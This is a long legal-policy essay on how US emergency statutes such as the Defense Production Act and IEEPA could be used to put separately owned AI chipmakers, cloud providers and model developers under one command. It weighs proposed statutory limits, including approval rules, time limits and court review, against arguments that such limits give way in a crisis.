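# Legal limits on using emergency powers to recombine a separated AI industry

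## A separated AI industry and the powers that could join it again

Structural separation is a rule that firms at one level of an industry may not own or control firms at another. Some American legal scholars want such a rule for artificial intelligence (AI), so that AI chipmakers, companies that rent out computing power and AI model developers stay under separate ownership and control. The rule would bind companies, but it would not settle what a president could do with emergency powers, which statutes give the executive for a declared emergency or for national defence. A government could use these powers to put the separate firms under one command without buying any of them. Congress could try to prevent that by writing limits into statute, such as expiry dates, compulsory votes or court review. Some people think that well-drafted limits would work. Others expect them to fail as soon as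 a crisis comes, and still others think that limits strict enough to work would be dangerous in a real AI emergency.

### Chips, cloud computing and models

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialised processors that run together for weeks or months. A handful of companies design and make these chips; Nvidia is the best known. Cloud companies buy them in bulk, install them in data centres and sell computing time to model developers. The finished model is a very long list of numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and a copy fits on a few disks. A chip factory, by contrast, takes years to build, and a data centre cannot be moved.

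In a statement to the US Senate, Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, said that a few firms dominate important parts of production in AI's hardware layer, which includes chips, and that three firms dominate the cloud layer. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, objected to this concentration because monopoly can distort markets, chill investment, hamper innovation, harm users, and threaten national security and resilience. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the concentration to the structure of the technology and found it both within and across the layers.

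The opinion piece *It's time for the government to regulate AI. Here's how* described structural separation as barring a business from operating at more than one layer, and compared it to the old American rule that keeps banks out of other lines of commerce. It also conceded that the public may want monopoly-sized firms at some layers because of economies of scale in computing power and data. Separation could therefore leave only one or two giants at each layer, each forbidden to buy firms at the next.

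There is also a political argument for separation, which is that it protects each firm's ability to say no to the others. It is this ability that emergency powers put at risk. The few people at the top of a company that made its own chips, ran its own data centres and trained its own models could build and use a very powerful system without any outside supplier's agreement. Under separation, the model developer needs a cloud company's agreement and the cloud company needs a chip maker's, so several boards have to agree to any large project.

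None of this is law. No US statute forbids a company to work at more than one level, and Google designs AI chips, sells cloud computing and trains the Gemini models. Antitrust authorities can challenge mergers and abuses only case by case. The question about emergency powers is therefore partly hypothetical, because it assumes a separation rule that Congress has not passed. But the powers already exist, and so does the pressure to use them. Sitaraman returned to the argument in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* just after the Chinese firm DeepSeek had matched or beaten American models with a fraction of the resources, which some called a "Sputnik moment". A rivalry of that kind is a likely reason for an emergency order.

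### Joining firms without buying them

Ownership determines who takes a factory's profits and appoints its managers, but not whose orders it fills next month. A government that can decide whose orders come first has little need to own the factory. The United States did not need to buy the mills to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production during the Korean War, a system Rozenshtein recounted in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

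The statute behind that rationing was the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It originally also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Because the power to direct industry survived, a president who wanted control of the whole AI chain today would find it easier to give the firms orders than to seize them.

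A separation rule about ownership would not stop a government office from directing all the companies, because it only forbids one company to control another. Companies that obeyed the office would also face little risk under the rule. Section 707 of the DPA protects anyone who complies with an order under the Act from damages and penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid. That section is one of the few parts of the Act that never expire, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress could write a separation rule that covered government direction as well as ownership and overrode section 707, but it would have to do so explicitly.

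Some writers on AI risk already treat recombination as a real possibility. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "US National Project" in which the federal government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. They leave open the research question of how such a project could bring in other developers' work. They say the project would centralise the ability to add safeguards and would limit the spread of dangerous models. But they also see a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of a harmful, lasting political order, and they list "authoritarian power grabs" among the failures the project would have to avoid.

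### An example order

An invented order makes the problem concrete. Suppose that Congress has passed a separation rule, and that some years later the president cites a threat to national defence and signs an order with three parts:

1. A chip maker must reserve its output of AI processors for a government programme.
2. A cloud company must host one large cluster of those processors.
3. Three competing model developers must place their weights on that cluster, under a single programme office.

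The next morning all five companies have the same shareholders, directors and names as before. But the chip maker can no longer choose its customers freely, the cloud company can no longer refuse the programme, and the developers no longer decide alone who runs their models. The companies have lost every power to refuse that separation was meant to protect. The president had to command only five companies to do this, which is easier in a concentrated industry because there are fewer firms at each level.

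Several statutes could each authorize part of the order to recombine the industry. They differ in what triggers them and in what happens to a firm that refuses to comply.

| Power | Trigger | What the president can do | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | A judgement that the order serves the national defence; no declared emergency | Put government contracts first, require firms to accept contracts, allocate materials, services and facilities | For wilful refusal, a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
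| DPA Title III | A determination that a defence need calls for government finance | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies | None; firms may decline |
| DPA Title VII, section 705 | A need for information to administer the Act or to study an industry | Demand reports and records, inspect premises | For wilful refusal, a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| DPA Title VII, section 708 | A defence need that calls for cooperation among firms | Sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors | None; firms may stay out |
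| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions with a foreign interest | For wilful violation, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison; civil fines besides |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclamation of war or threat of war or, for radio devices, of another national emergency | Close communications equipment, or put it under government use and control | Up to $1,000 and a year in prison for a person, $5,000 for a company; more with intent to injure the United States |

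The DPA fines are trivial for companies of this size, but the prospect of a criminal charge is not. Rozenshtein reported that, for this reason, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, expects a firm to obey under protest and sue.

### Title I: priority, acceptance and allocation

Title I is the strongest of these powers and also one of the easiest to invoke. The president needs only to judge an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and the statute defines national defence widely. According to Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, the definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems. Presidents have interpreted it broadly. Donald Trump used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic,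 and Joe Biden used it in 2022 to speed up the production of baby formula. Mehra thinks the statute authorised neither use.

Title I does not require a declared emergency, so a limit that applied only to declared emergencies would not cover it. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve the DPA Modernization Act. The bill would let the president use Title I's priority power only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). As of August, the Senate had no companion bill.

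First, Title I allows priority orders, which put government contracts ahead of a firm's other work. Federal regulations rate these contracts DO or DX, and a firm must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then everything else. Rozenshtein calls this power the Act's "workhorse", regularly used for defence procurement, including software. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* records proposals to use it as the example order does, to obtain chips ahead of private buyers and cloud computing in a crisis.

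The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relays a November 2026 *Washington Post* report that Pentagon leaders considered using the Defense Production Act as leverage to make Nvidia's board rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act gives the government no power over a company's personnel, but an administration official told the *Washington Post* that the government could use it to make Nvidia divert some of its chip output to lower-paying military work. The Pentagon denied that its leaders had discussed or proposed any such thing.

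If the order took all of a chip maker's output, the president might also need to find that the chips are a "scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the government cannot meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service presents this finding as a general condition on Title I, but the statute requires it only for orders that control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Either way, a president could probably make the finding for advanced AI chips fairly easily.

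Title I also lets the president require a capable firm to accept and perform a contract, and lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. An allocation order is the natural tool for reaching the cloud company's cluster and the developers' weights, but allocation is the least tested part of the Act. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that governments have barely used the power since the Korean War. Accounts of its use in the pandemic conflict. Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and the Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies, while the Institute for Law & AI writes that the Biden administration never invoked it and that nobody had since the Cold War. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did use it at least once, in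 April 2020, to allocate certain masks and gloves to domestic use ahead of export, though that is a much narrower use than deciding who may run an AI model.

All of these powers are temporary, and Congress has recently extended them in short steps. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved their expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The stopgap funding act, which runs to the same date, became law at the start of September after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

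### Money, information and agreements

Title III lets the government lend, guarantee loans, buy or subsidise once the president, or in some cases an agency head, determines that a product is essential to national defence and that industry needs help to supply it. In March 2023 Biden made such a determination for printed circuit boards and for advanced packaging, a late stage of chip manufacture. These determinations can be broad. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that money from a $1 billion appropriation made in 2025 went to a gas pipeline, coal plants, a coal export terminal and power lines in Virginia, based on presidential findings that gas capacity and grid equipment are essential to defence. The statute that appropriated the money did not direct that it be spent on energy.

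A billion dollars is small compared with the cost of a frontier data centre, but the Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027. Spending more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies for a single shortfall requires an act of Congress. The president must also notify Congress before making loans above that sum, but may waive the notice in a national emergency. For the example order, the government could use Title III to pay for the cluster and set conditions on who runs it. The government can also become a part-owner, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the DPA Modernization Act would set rules for equity investments under the DPA. Firms can refuse the money, so the government can use Title III to recombine only firms that agree to it.

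Title VII includes the power to demand information. Before 2023, the Commerce Department used this power, found in section 705, mostly for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended its use to ongoing reporting by developers of the most capable models. They had to report their training runs, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

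Mehra argued that this went beyond the Act, because the Act's purpose is to secure the supply of goods for defence and the order mainly collected information about speculative future harms. The Institute for Law & AI found the public arguments against the order "legally dubious", though it agreed that indefinite peacetime reporting was unusual compared with earlier surveys. History supports Mehra's reading, but the wording of section 705 seems to favour the Institute's, since it covers studies of industry and whatever information the president thinks "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the dispute remained theoretical. A similar reporting duty would help the programme office prepare for a recombination by showing it which firms have which weights and how well they guard them.

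Title VII also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, which give the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The three developers could use such an agreement to gain access to the cluster without an allocation order.

### Powers over foreign dealings and communications

Presidents invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, more than any other emergency statute. The Institute for Law & AI counted it as the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, the 1976 law on how presidents declare and renew emergencies. IEEPA applies only to threats that come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and it lets the president regulate only transactions that involve a foreign country or national. It exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and it is unsettled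 whether model weights count as informational materials.

IEEPA's foreign element makes it a poor tool for commanding an American chip maker to serve an American programme. A president could still use it to help the programme indirectly, by prohibiting sales of chips or computing time to foreign customers, which would free capacity for the cluster, or by blocking a foreign investor who objected. Executive Order 14110 used IEEPA for a proposed rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, relying on an emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015. An old emergency can thus support a new order in a field that the president who declared it did not have in mind.

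Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, after a proclamation of war or national emergency, the president may close, or authorise the government to use and control, any device that emits electromagnetic radiation within a broad band of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress had radio beacons in mind. The Institute for Law & AI, which cites the provision by its US Code number, 606(c), thinks the definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres that developers use, but doubts that courts would accept this and calls such a use "completely unprecedented". A separate subsection covers facilities for wire communication. It requires a proclamation of a state or threat of war and obliges the government to pay the owners just compensation. On a generous reading, section 706 might let the government control the cluster without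 taking ownership of it, but it gives no power over chip production and little over weights.

### Existing products or new ones

Most of the example order therefore depends on Title I, and lawyers disagree about how far Title I applies to AI. The disagreement began to matter in practice in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over the company's limits on military uses. Rozenshtein's analysis depends on whether the Act can compel a company to supply something it does not already make, or can only redirect what it already sells.

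Federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have taken the broad view that a firm must accept contracts even for products it does not ordinarily make. Baker replies that the text does not go that far, and that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for powers of vast economic or political importance, also supports Baker's reading. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that the doctrine would require new legislation before an agency could license AI models.

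Commerce Department regulations give the narrow view some support. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a company may reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the same regulation lets the department direct otherwise, so the executive can withdraw this protection whenever it chooses.

Much then depends on how one describes the demand. Suppose the government wants Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. Its lawyers would argue that the weights and capabilities are the same and only the conditions of sale differ, and the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Bullock thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein gives the government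 a slight edge because the allocation language is so broad.

An order to retrain the model to remove restraints built in by training looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could argue that the DPA's text covers such an order, because its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. However, when the FBI asked courts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused. That case arose under the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that grants no industrial powers, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA. Retraining would also raise a free-speech objection if courts treat a developer's training choices as expression.

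In light of this dispute, the example order is stronger for chips and hosting than for model weights. Chips are an existing product and hosting is an existing service, and the demand for them differs from ordinary defence procurement mainly in scale. Leading developers with closed models sell access to them but keep the weights, so a developer could argue that handing weights to a programme office is a service it has never performed. The government could answer that several developers already run their models in other companies' data centres, and that the order changes only who gives the instructions there. This repeats the dispute over Claude's contract terms, and the breadth of the allocation power would again help the government. The First Amendment would probably not help the developers, since Mark and Scher conclude that it likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The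 programme office would have a much weaker case if it then ordered the three developers to train a joint model from what they had contributed, because none of them has ever sold such a thing.

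## The case that well-drafted limits can hold

In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four old national emergencies were still in effect, one from 1933, and that they gave the president access to hundreds of powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A declared emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it, and Congress could end it sooner by a vote that the president could not veto. These limits did not work very well. *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* (Goitein 2022) reports that presidents had declared 75 emergencies under the Act by May 2022, and that 41 were still in effect.

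People who believe in statutory limits blame the weakness of the National Emergencies Act (NEA) on its drafting. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overturn executive action without sending its decision to the president for signature or veto. Congress then had to rewrite the NEA so that the president could veto a vote to end an emergency. The Act also required each house to meet every six months to consider such a vote, but it set no penalty for failing to meet, and for decades neither house did. The Act does not define an emergency because a Senate committee removed the definition, fearing that broad wording would give the president extra authority. The committee left the definition to the individual statutes, most of which do not define the term either.

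Still, the Act's weakness was at least partly deliberate. Ackerman (2004) notes in *The Emergency Constitution* that in 1975 Congress rejected an amendment that would have ended every emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. The executive and its supporters in Congress blocked the tougher limits. Better drafting would therefore work only if Congress one day passed the kind of limits it rejected in 1975.

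### Who has to win the vote

The NEA contains a disapproval rule, under which an emergency continues unless Congress votes to end it. Under an approval rule, an emergency lapses within days or weeks unless Congress votes to continue it, so inaction by Congress ends the emergency instead of prolonging it.

Legislators often don't try to end an emergency. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* (2023) points out that oversight takes a lot of staff work, rarely makes news and brings voters no local benefits. A legislator who tries to end an emergency also risks being blamed if something then goes wrong. This reluctance helps the president under a disapproval rule, because the president keeps the power unless Congress acts and needs only a little over a third of one house to sustain a veto. An approval rule instead requires the president to win a majority in both houses by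 a set date.

An approval rule also avoids the problem in *Chadha*. A resolution to continue an emergency goes to the president like any other bill, and a president who wants the power will sign it.

Goitein, who studies emergency powers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal-leaning law institute, supports a version with a 30-day limit. Any member of Congress could force a vote, and senators could not filibuster it. Without those two provisions, a minority could end the use of emergency powers in a genuine emergency by delaying the vote. If Congress approved, the emergency could run for up to a year, and each renewal would need another vote.

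She compares emergency statutes to an advance medical directive. They record Congress's best guess about what a president might need before Congress has time to act. Once Congress can act, the president should have to ask it, just as a doctor should ask a patient who has woken up. An approval rule also removes a bad incentive, because at present the person who declares the emergency also gains the powers.

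### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wanted a rule that would become harder to satisfy over time. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly about the power to detain suspects without the usual evidence. His "supermajoritarian escalator" has five steps:

1. The president acts alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks at most if it is not.
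2. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
3. The next two months require 60 per cent.
4. The two months after that require 70 per cent.
5. Every later extension requires 80 per cent.

On the fastest timetable, the president needs 80 per cent of the legislature's votes to extend the emergency after just over six months. Ackerman expects almost any legislature to approve at first, and accepts this because legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it once or twice to show that they take the threat seriously, then vote against extending it. The president will soon need the opposition's votes, and so has a reason to use the powers with restraint. The governing party also finds it harder to campaign as the nation's only defender when the emergency depends on its opponents' support.

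A president might try to escape the rising majority requirement by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one. Ackerman answers in a footnote that the majority required for a new declaration would fall only gradually, on the same timetable as it rose.

The design also depends on informed legislators, since a president who must win over the opposition has a strong motive to hide embarrassing facts. Opposition members would therefore chair the oversight committees and hold a majority on them. The executive would have to give these committees immediate access to all its documents, and the committees would report to their colleagues before each vote, in secret session if necessary.

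Such limits have some precedent. South Africa's constitution allows a simple majority to approve an emergency for 21 days and then for up to three months, after which every extension needs 60 per cent. In the Roman Republic a dictator served for at most six months, and by Ackerman's account none of about ninety dictators overstayed. But Rome had a small aristocracy that rotated through its offices, and he does not think the Roman system would suit a modern state. He also worries that South Africa's 60 per cent threshold is too low, because one party then held almost two-thirds of the seats.

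He rejects an absolute time limit, such as Poland's, which allows only one extension, because a government facing a danger that outlasts the limit would be tempted to break the law. Others on the same side support an absolute limit. Goitein favours a cap of five years, because a problem that old is no longer unexpected and Congress can pass ordinary laws about it. The Heritage Foundation prefers two years, by analogy with the constitutional rule that Congress must renew the army's funding every two years, even during an invasion.

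Ackerman's proposal is hard to apply to AI because he designed it for attacks that cause panic but leave the government standing, and he accepts that unlimited power "may well be a plausible response" to a threat to the state's existence. Anyone who applies its escalator to an AI emergency therefore has to argue that the emergency would not threaten the state's existence.

The escalator also faces a constitutional difficulty. He generally opposes rules by which one Congress requires later ones to reach a supermajority, but he defends the escalator because the Constitution itself treats suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, as exceptional. It gives no such status to directing industry. The escalator's upper steps would therefore be hard to defend in an AI statute, though a series of short terms, each approved by a simple majority, would not be.

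### Support from the right

Conservatives and libertarians have reached much the same position. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants emergencies to expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them. It would also cover IEEPA, the basis of most declared emergencies, with a 90-day limit. Some of the reform bills exempt IEEPA.

The Heritage Foundation supports a 30-day approval rule, but it expects Congress to check presidents mainly when the opposing party controls Congress. It would prefer that Congress repeal every emergency power it could replace by legislating quickly.

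Thallam (2024) argues in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* that a vote of Congress gives an emergency response political legitimacy, and that a real emergency should be obvious enough to win one. This argument might appeal to a president. Thallam, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who testified in a personal capacity, had worked on a 30-day bill as a Senate aide. Democrats and Republicans on the committee objected to different emergencies, but Thallam could not recall a member who disagreed with the principle.

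In May 2024 Thallam and Goitein testified to the same Senate committee alongside a vice president of the Cato Institute. According to Schmidt's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, a 30-day bill cleared committees in both houses that December with one vote against. The bill went no further. The agreement is real, and it makes sense for people who don't know which party will hold the presidency next. It is weaker evidence of how the same legislators would vote in the week after an attack.

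### Limits that work without a lawsuit

The Heritage Foundation doubts that courts would enforce a legal definition of "emergency", because judges know little about terrorism or disease, have to decide quickly on poor information, and worry about constraining a later president. Ackerman also doubts that written standards are enough on their own, because "lawyers are cheap" and a president can always find some who will stretch the words. Both objections are weaker against a limit that anyone can check, such as a date or a vote count.

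If the law requires 80 votes in the Senate and the president carries on after getting only 75, Ackerman argues, the breach is "plain for all to see". A court can say so without a complicated opinion, and officials throughout the government have to decide whether to keep obeying the president. He thinks at least some would follow the law. He also wants officials who invent grounds for a detention to face damages afterwards, and agencies to compensate innocent detainees out of their own budgets, so that overusing the power costs them money.

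In the example order, many of the people who would have to carry out the instructions work for the five companies. Someone at each developer has to copy the weights, and the company's lawyers will probably want to see the order first. If the order has expired, they can advise the company to refuse without making any argument about national security.

Less encouragingly, Goitein reports that firms that fear penalties under American sanctions "overcomply", refusing even transactions that the government has licensed. The same caution would lead a company's lawyers to advise obeying a DPA order, because a firm that refuses risks prosecution while section 707 protects one that complies. For company lawyers to act as a check, Congress would have to end that protection on the day an order expires and protect firms that refuse expired orders.

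Investors and allied governments could add pressure. Shareholders would ask why a chip maker was still turning away its best customers after the order had lapsed, and a foreign government using the cloud company might ask who else was now running programmes there. This part of the argument is plausible but largely speculative, and it fails if the order is secret.

### A package for AI

Most of these proposals would amend the NEA, which Thallam compares to the lock on a vault full of emergency powers. Title I of the DPA is outside the vault, because it needs no declared emergency. A package for AI would therefore have to attach its limits to each order, under whatever statute the president issued it. None of these writers drafted such a package, but their proposals, together with a bar on sharing between firms, suggest something like this:

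| Limit | What the statute would require | Effect on the example order |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | A serious attack or accident has already happened, and a judge certifies that ordinary law cannot deal with it | A rival country's progress in AI would not justify the order |
| Short term | Every order lapses after 30 days, and the president may not reissue it on the same facts | The programme office loses its authority on day 31 |
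| Approval rule | Both houses must vote to extend the order, and any member can force the vote | The president needs two majorities within the month |
| Fast court review | A named court rules within days on whether the president met the conditions | A developer can get a ruling before it hands over its weights |
| Disclosure | Opposition-led committees see the whole order at once, and the public sees a version without the secrets | Opponents know which firms the order covers before they vote |
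| Bar on sharing | No order may place one firm's weights or data within reach of another firm, or in a common pool | The third part of the order is void from the start |

The trigger combines an actual attack with a judge's certificate. Ackerman insists on an actual attack because security services always report serious threats, usually in secret, so a president could cite a "clear and present danger" at almost any time. The judge's certificate comes from the Militia Act of 1792. The Heritage Foundation recounts that George Washington could not call out the militia against an insurrection until a judge had certified that local law enforcement could not cope, and that he complied with the Act during the Whiskey Rebellion of 1794. Under the Act, a judge's hesitation left the president without the power, while in an ordinary lawsuit it usually leaves the president's order in force.

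The bar on sharing has to apply from the first hour of an emergency. A prisoner is released when an emergency detention ends, but a programme office that copied model weights on day one will still have them on day 31. Time limits work better for the chip maker and the cloud company, which can go back to their old customers.

### What would prove this position wrong

A high approval rate would not by itself show that the limits fail. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations under a bill setting a 30-day deadline for approval, though declarations might be fewer or shorter. If presidents stopped declaring doubtful emergencies because they expected to lose, Congress could approve every remaining declaration and the rule would still be working. The case for limits would be much weaker if legislatures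 with approval rules kept renewing emergencies for years after the danger had passed, or approved ones that were plainly pretexts.

The position would also be seriously weakened if a president ignored a missed vote and officials and companies kept obeying, since it relies on them to notice and refuse. It would be weakened too if Congress abolished the limits in the first serious crisis, which Ackerman concedes it could do by simple majority. He hopes that legislators who would readily extend an emergency by two months would hesitate to destroy the framework itself, and that a framework that survived one or two attempts to abolish it would be harder to repeal later.

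Finally, the limits could work as written and still fail to keep the industry separate if the president got the same cooperation under a statute the package did not cover, or by threatening the companies without issuing an order.

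## The case that legal limits give way in a crisis

Sceptics doubt that limits like these would last long enough for a president to need a way round them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government carried out immigration sweeps, held people without charge, interrogated prisoners coercively and wiretapped Americans without warrants. Most of this would have counted as illegal if the government had done it to ordinary criminal suspects the day before the attacks. Yet Posner writes in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* (2013) that no one disputes that the courts gave the executive a "nearly free pass" for at least the first five to seven years of the conflict with al-Qaeda.

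### Why Congress and the courts defer

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, have made the fullest case that legal limits will always give way in a crisis. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that courts should not second-guess security policy in an emergency. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they make the broader factual claim that neither law nor the separation of powers does much to constrain a modern president, even in ordinary times. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, sets out their reasoning in detail before disputing it.

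According to this argument, the executive can decide quickly because it is a hierarchy with trained staff and secret intelligence. Congress and the courts work mostly in public and know much less about the threat. Judges also worry that the public will not accept unelected lawyers overruling a president on security. Congress usually fails to foresee the crisis, then grants broad new powers once it has begun, and the courts get involved even later. It is therefore sensible for each judge and legislator to defer to the executive's judgement.

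Suppose a developer covered by the example order asks a judge to stop the transfer of its weights. The government replies in a sealed filing that a hostile state will have a dangerous system within weeks. The judge cannot check this claim, and would share the blame for a disaster if she stopped the transfer and the claim were true. Most judges would then look for a reading of the statute that let the order stand.

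Posner and Vermeule think judges can nearly always find such a reading, because statutes contain exceptions and elastic standards. They count the NEA and IEEPA among the post-Nixon laws that failed to restrain presidents as Congress intended. They report that court orders account for less than 4 per cent of releases from the Guantánamo Bay prison. That figure probably understates the courts' influence, since a government that expects to lose in court may release a prisoner first. Posner acknowledges a dispute over whether the courts' later resistance changed policy or only coincided with changes the executive was making anyway.

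The legal theorist Stephen Holmes thinks emergencies need more rules. When his daughter needed an urgent blood transfusion, two nurses read her blood type aloud from the bag and the chart, then swapped and read it again. This took time but guarded against a common and dangerous mistake. Posner answers that rules suit situations that recur, because people learn from experience which rules work, while an unfamiliar emergency requires judgement. Even a hospital, for example, has to break its hand-washing rule if the soap runs out.

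Posner's answer is a good objection to the bar on sharing weights, which forbids one response whatever the facts. It is a weaker objection to an approval rule. A president who must win a vote by day 30 can still respond in any lawful way until then, so Congress does not need to have foreseen the kind of emergency.

Posner also rejects the hope that officials will refuse to carry out unlawful orders, because he doubts that subordinates can restrain a president who sees an interest in going ahead. This is a serious objection to Ackerman, who expects at least some officials to follow the law. It applies less to the engineers and lawyers at the five companies, because the president cannot dismiss them, though the president can threaten their employers with prosecution.

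### Voters as the remaining check

Posner and Vermeule think that presidents are constrained by their need for the public's trust. Voters know much less than the president about whether a policy is necessary. A president with good motives therefore has a reason to do things that one with bad motives would lose too much by doing, such as disclosing information, appointing people from the other party or sharing power with opponents. Even presidents who cannot run again have this incentive, because they care about their place in history.

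Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, presumably because they expected voters to dislike it. But repression generally rose substantially once a government had declared one, so elections seem to be a better check on declaring an emergency than on what the government does afterwards.

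This check would probably do little to constrain the example order. Posner argues that a government can hide how it makes security policy but not the result, because everyone can see whether terrorists have killed civilians. Voters could not as easily see who was running three developers' models on a guarded cluster, or for what purpose. If the programme went well, they might hear only that the country had stayed ahead of its rivals.

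### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gives a different reason for pessimism, which is that government stays larger after a crisis than it was before. His *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) attributes the growth of American government in the twentieth century mainly to the First World War, the Depression and the Second World War. The government taxed, spent and regulated more in each crisis. Much of the added power went away afterwards, but government never shrank to its earlier size, according to a summary of the argument by the economics website Econlib. Higgs called this a ratchet effect.

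The DPA's history fits this pattern, since several of its powers lapsed in 1953 but the power to direct industry remains. Other evidence for the ratchet is weaker. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that federal employment rose from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024. The American population more than doubled in that time, so federal employment per resident fell. Headcount is also a poor measure of legal power, because a president can direct an entire industry with a small office.

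Posner and Vermeule disagree with Higgs here. In *Accommodating Emergencies* they criticise the ratchet theory and the theory that panic produces bad policy, because civil libertarians use both to argue for strict courts. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, an otherwise critical review of *Terror in the Balance*, called their points against these theories "cogent". Limits could give way during a crisis and the powers still recede afterwards. But a reformer who wants a separated AI industry has much more to fear if Higgs is right as well, because the programme office might then become permanent.

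### How two statutes outgrew their wars

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. Section 5(b) gave the president wartime power to control foreign exchange, gold exports and some transfers of credit and property, but excluded credit for purely domestic transactions. On 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, Franklin Roosevelt cited the Act to close every bank in the country, although the United States was at peace and the banking panic was largely domestic.

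Three days later, Congress approved the closure and rewrote section 5(b), which had applied only in wartime, to cover any national emergency that a president declared. The House debated the bill for about forty minutes. This example strongly supports the sceptics' case, because Congress could have objected that the president had misused a war statute but instead removed the limit he had ignored.

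Later presidents found more uses for the section. Roosevelt relied on it in 1941 to control consumer credit, and after Pearl Harbor Congress extended it to any property in which a foreigner had an interest. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson used it to restrict American companies' investment abroad, citing an emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over Korea. Nixon put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports in 1971. Government lawyers later defended the surcharge under section 5(b), and an appeals court upheld it in 1975.

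The reforms of the 1970s reversed part of this growth. Congress passed the NEA in 1976. In 1977 it confined the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime, apart from some existing embargoes and controls, and created IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. IEEPA required a threat from abroad and did not let the president confiscate foreign property. Congress restored a power to confiscate in October 2001, but only when the country is fighting or under attack.

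The 1977 reform narrowed the president's power considerably, but IEEPA kept the old Act's language about regulating imports. No president used that language to impose tariffs until 2025, when Donald Trump relied on it to tax goods from nearly every trading partner. The Supreme Court rejected that use in 2026.

Congress expanded the DPA by widening its definition of "national defense". In 1950 the definition centred on the armed forces, atomic energy and military aid to allies. Congress added emergency preparedness, including preparation for natural disasters, in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. In a Cato Institute study, *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) calls this an "ever-expanding definition" that lets presidents of both parties subsidise favoured industries.

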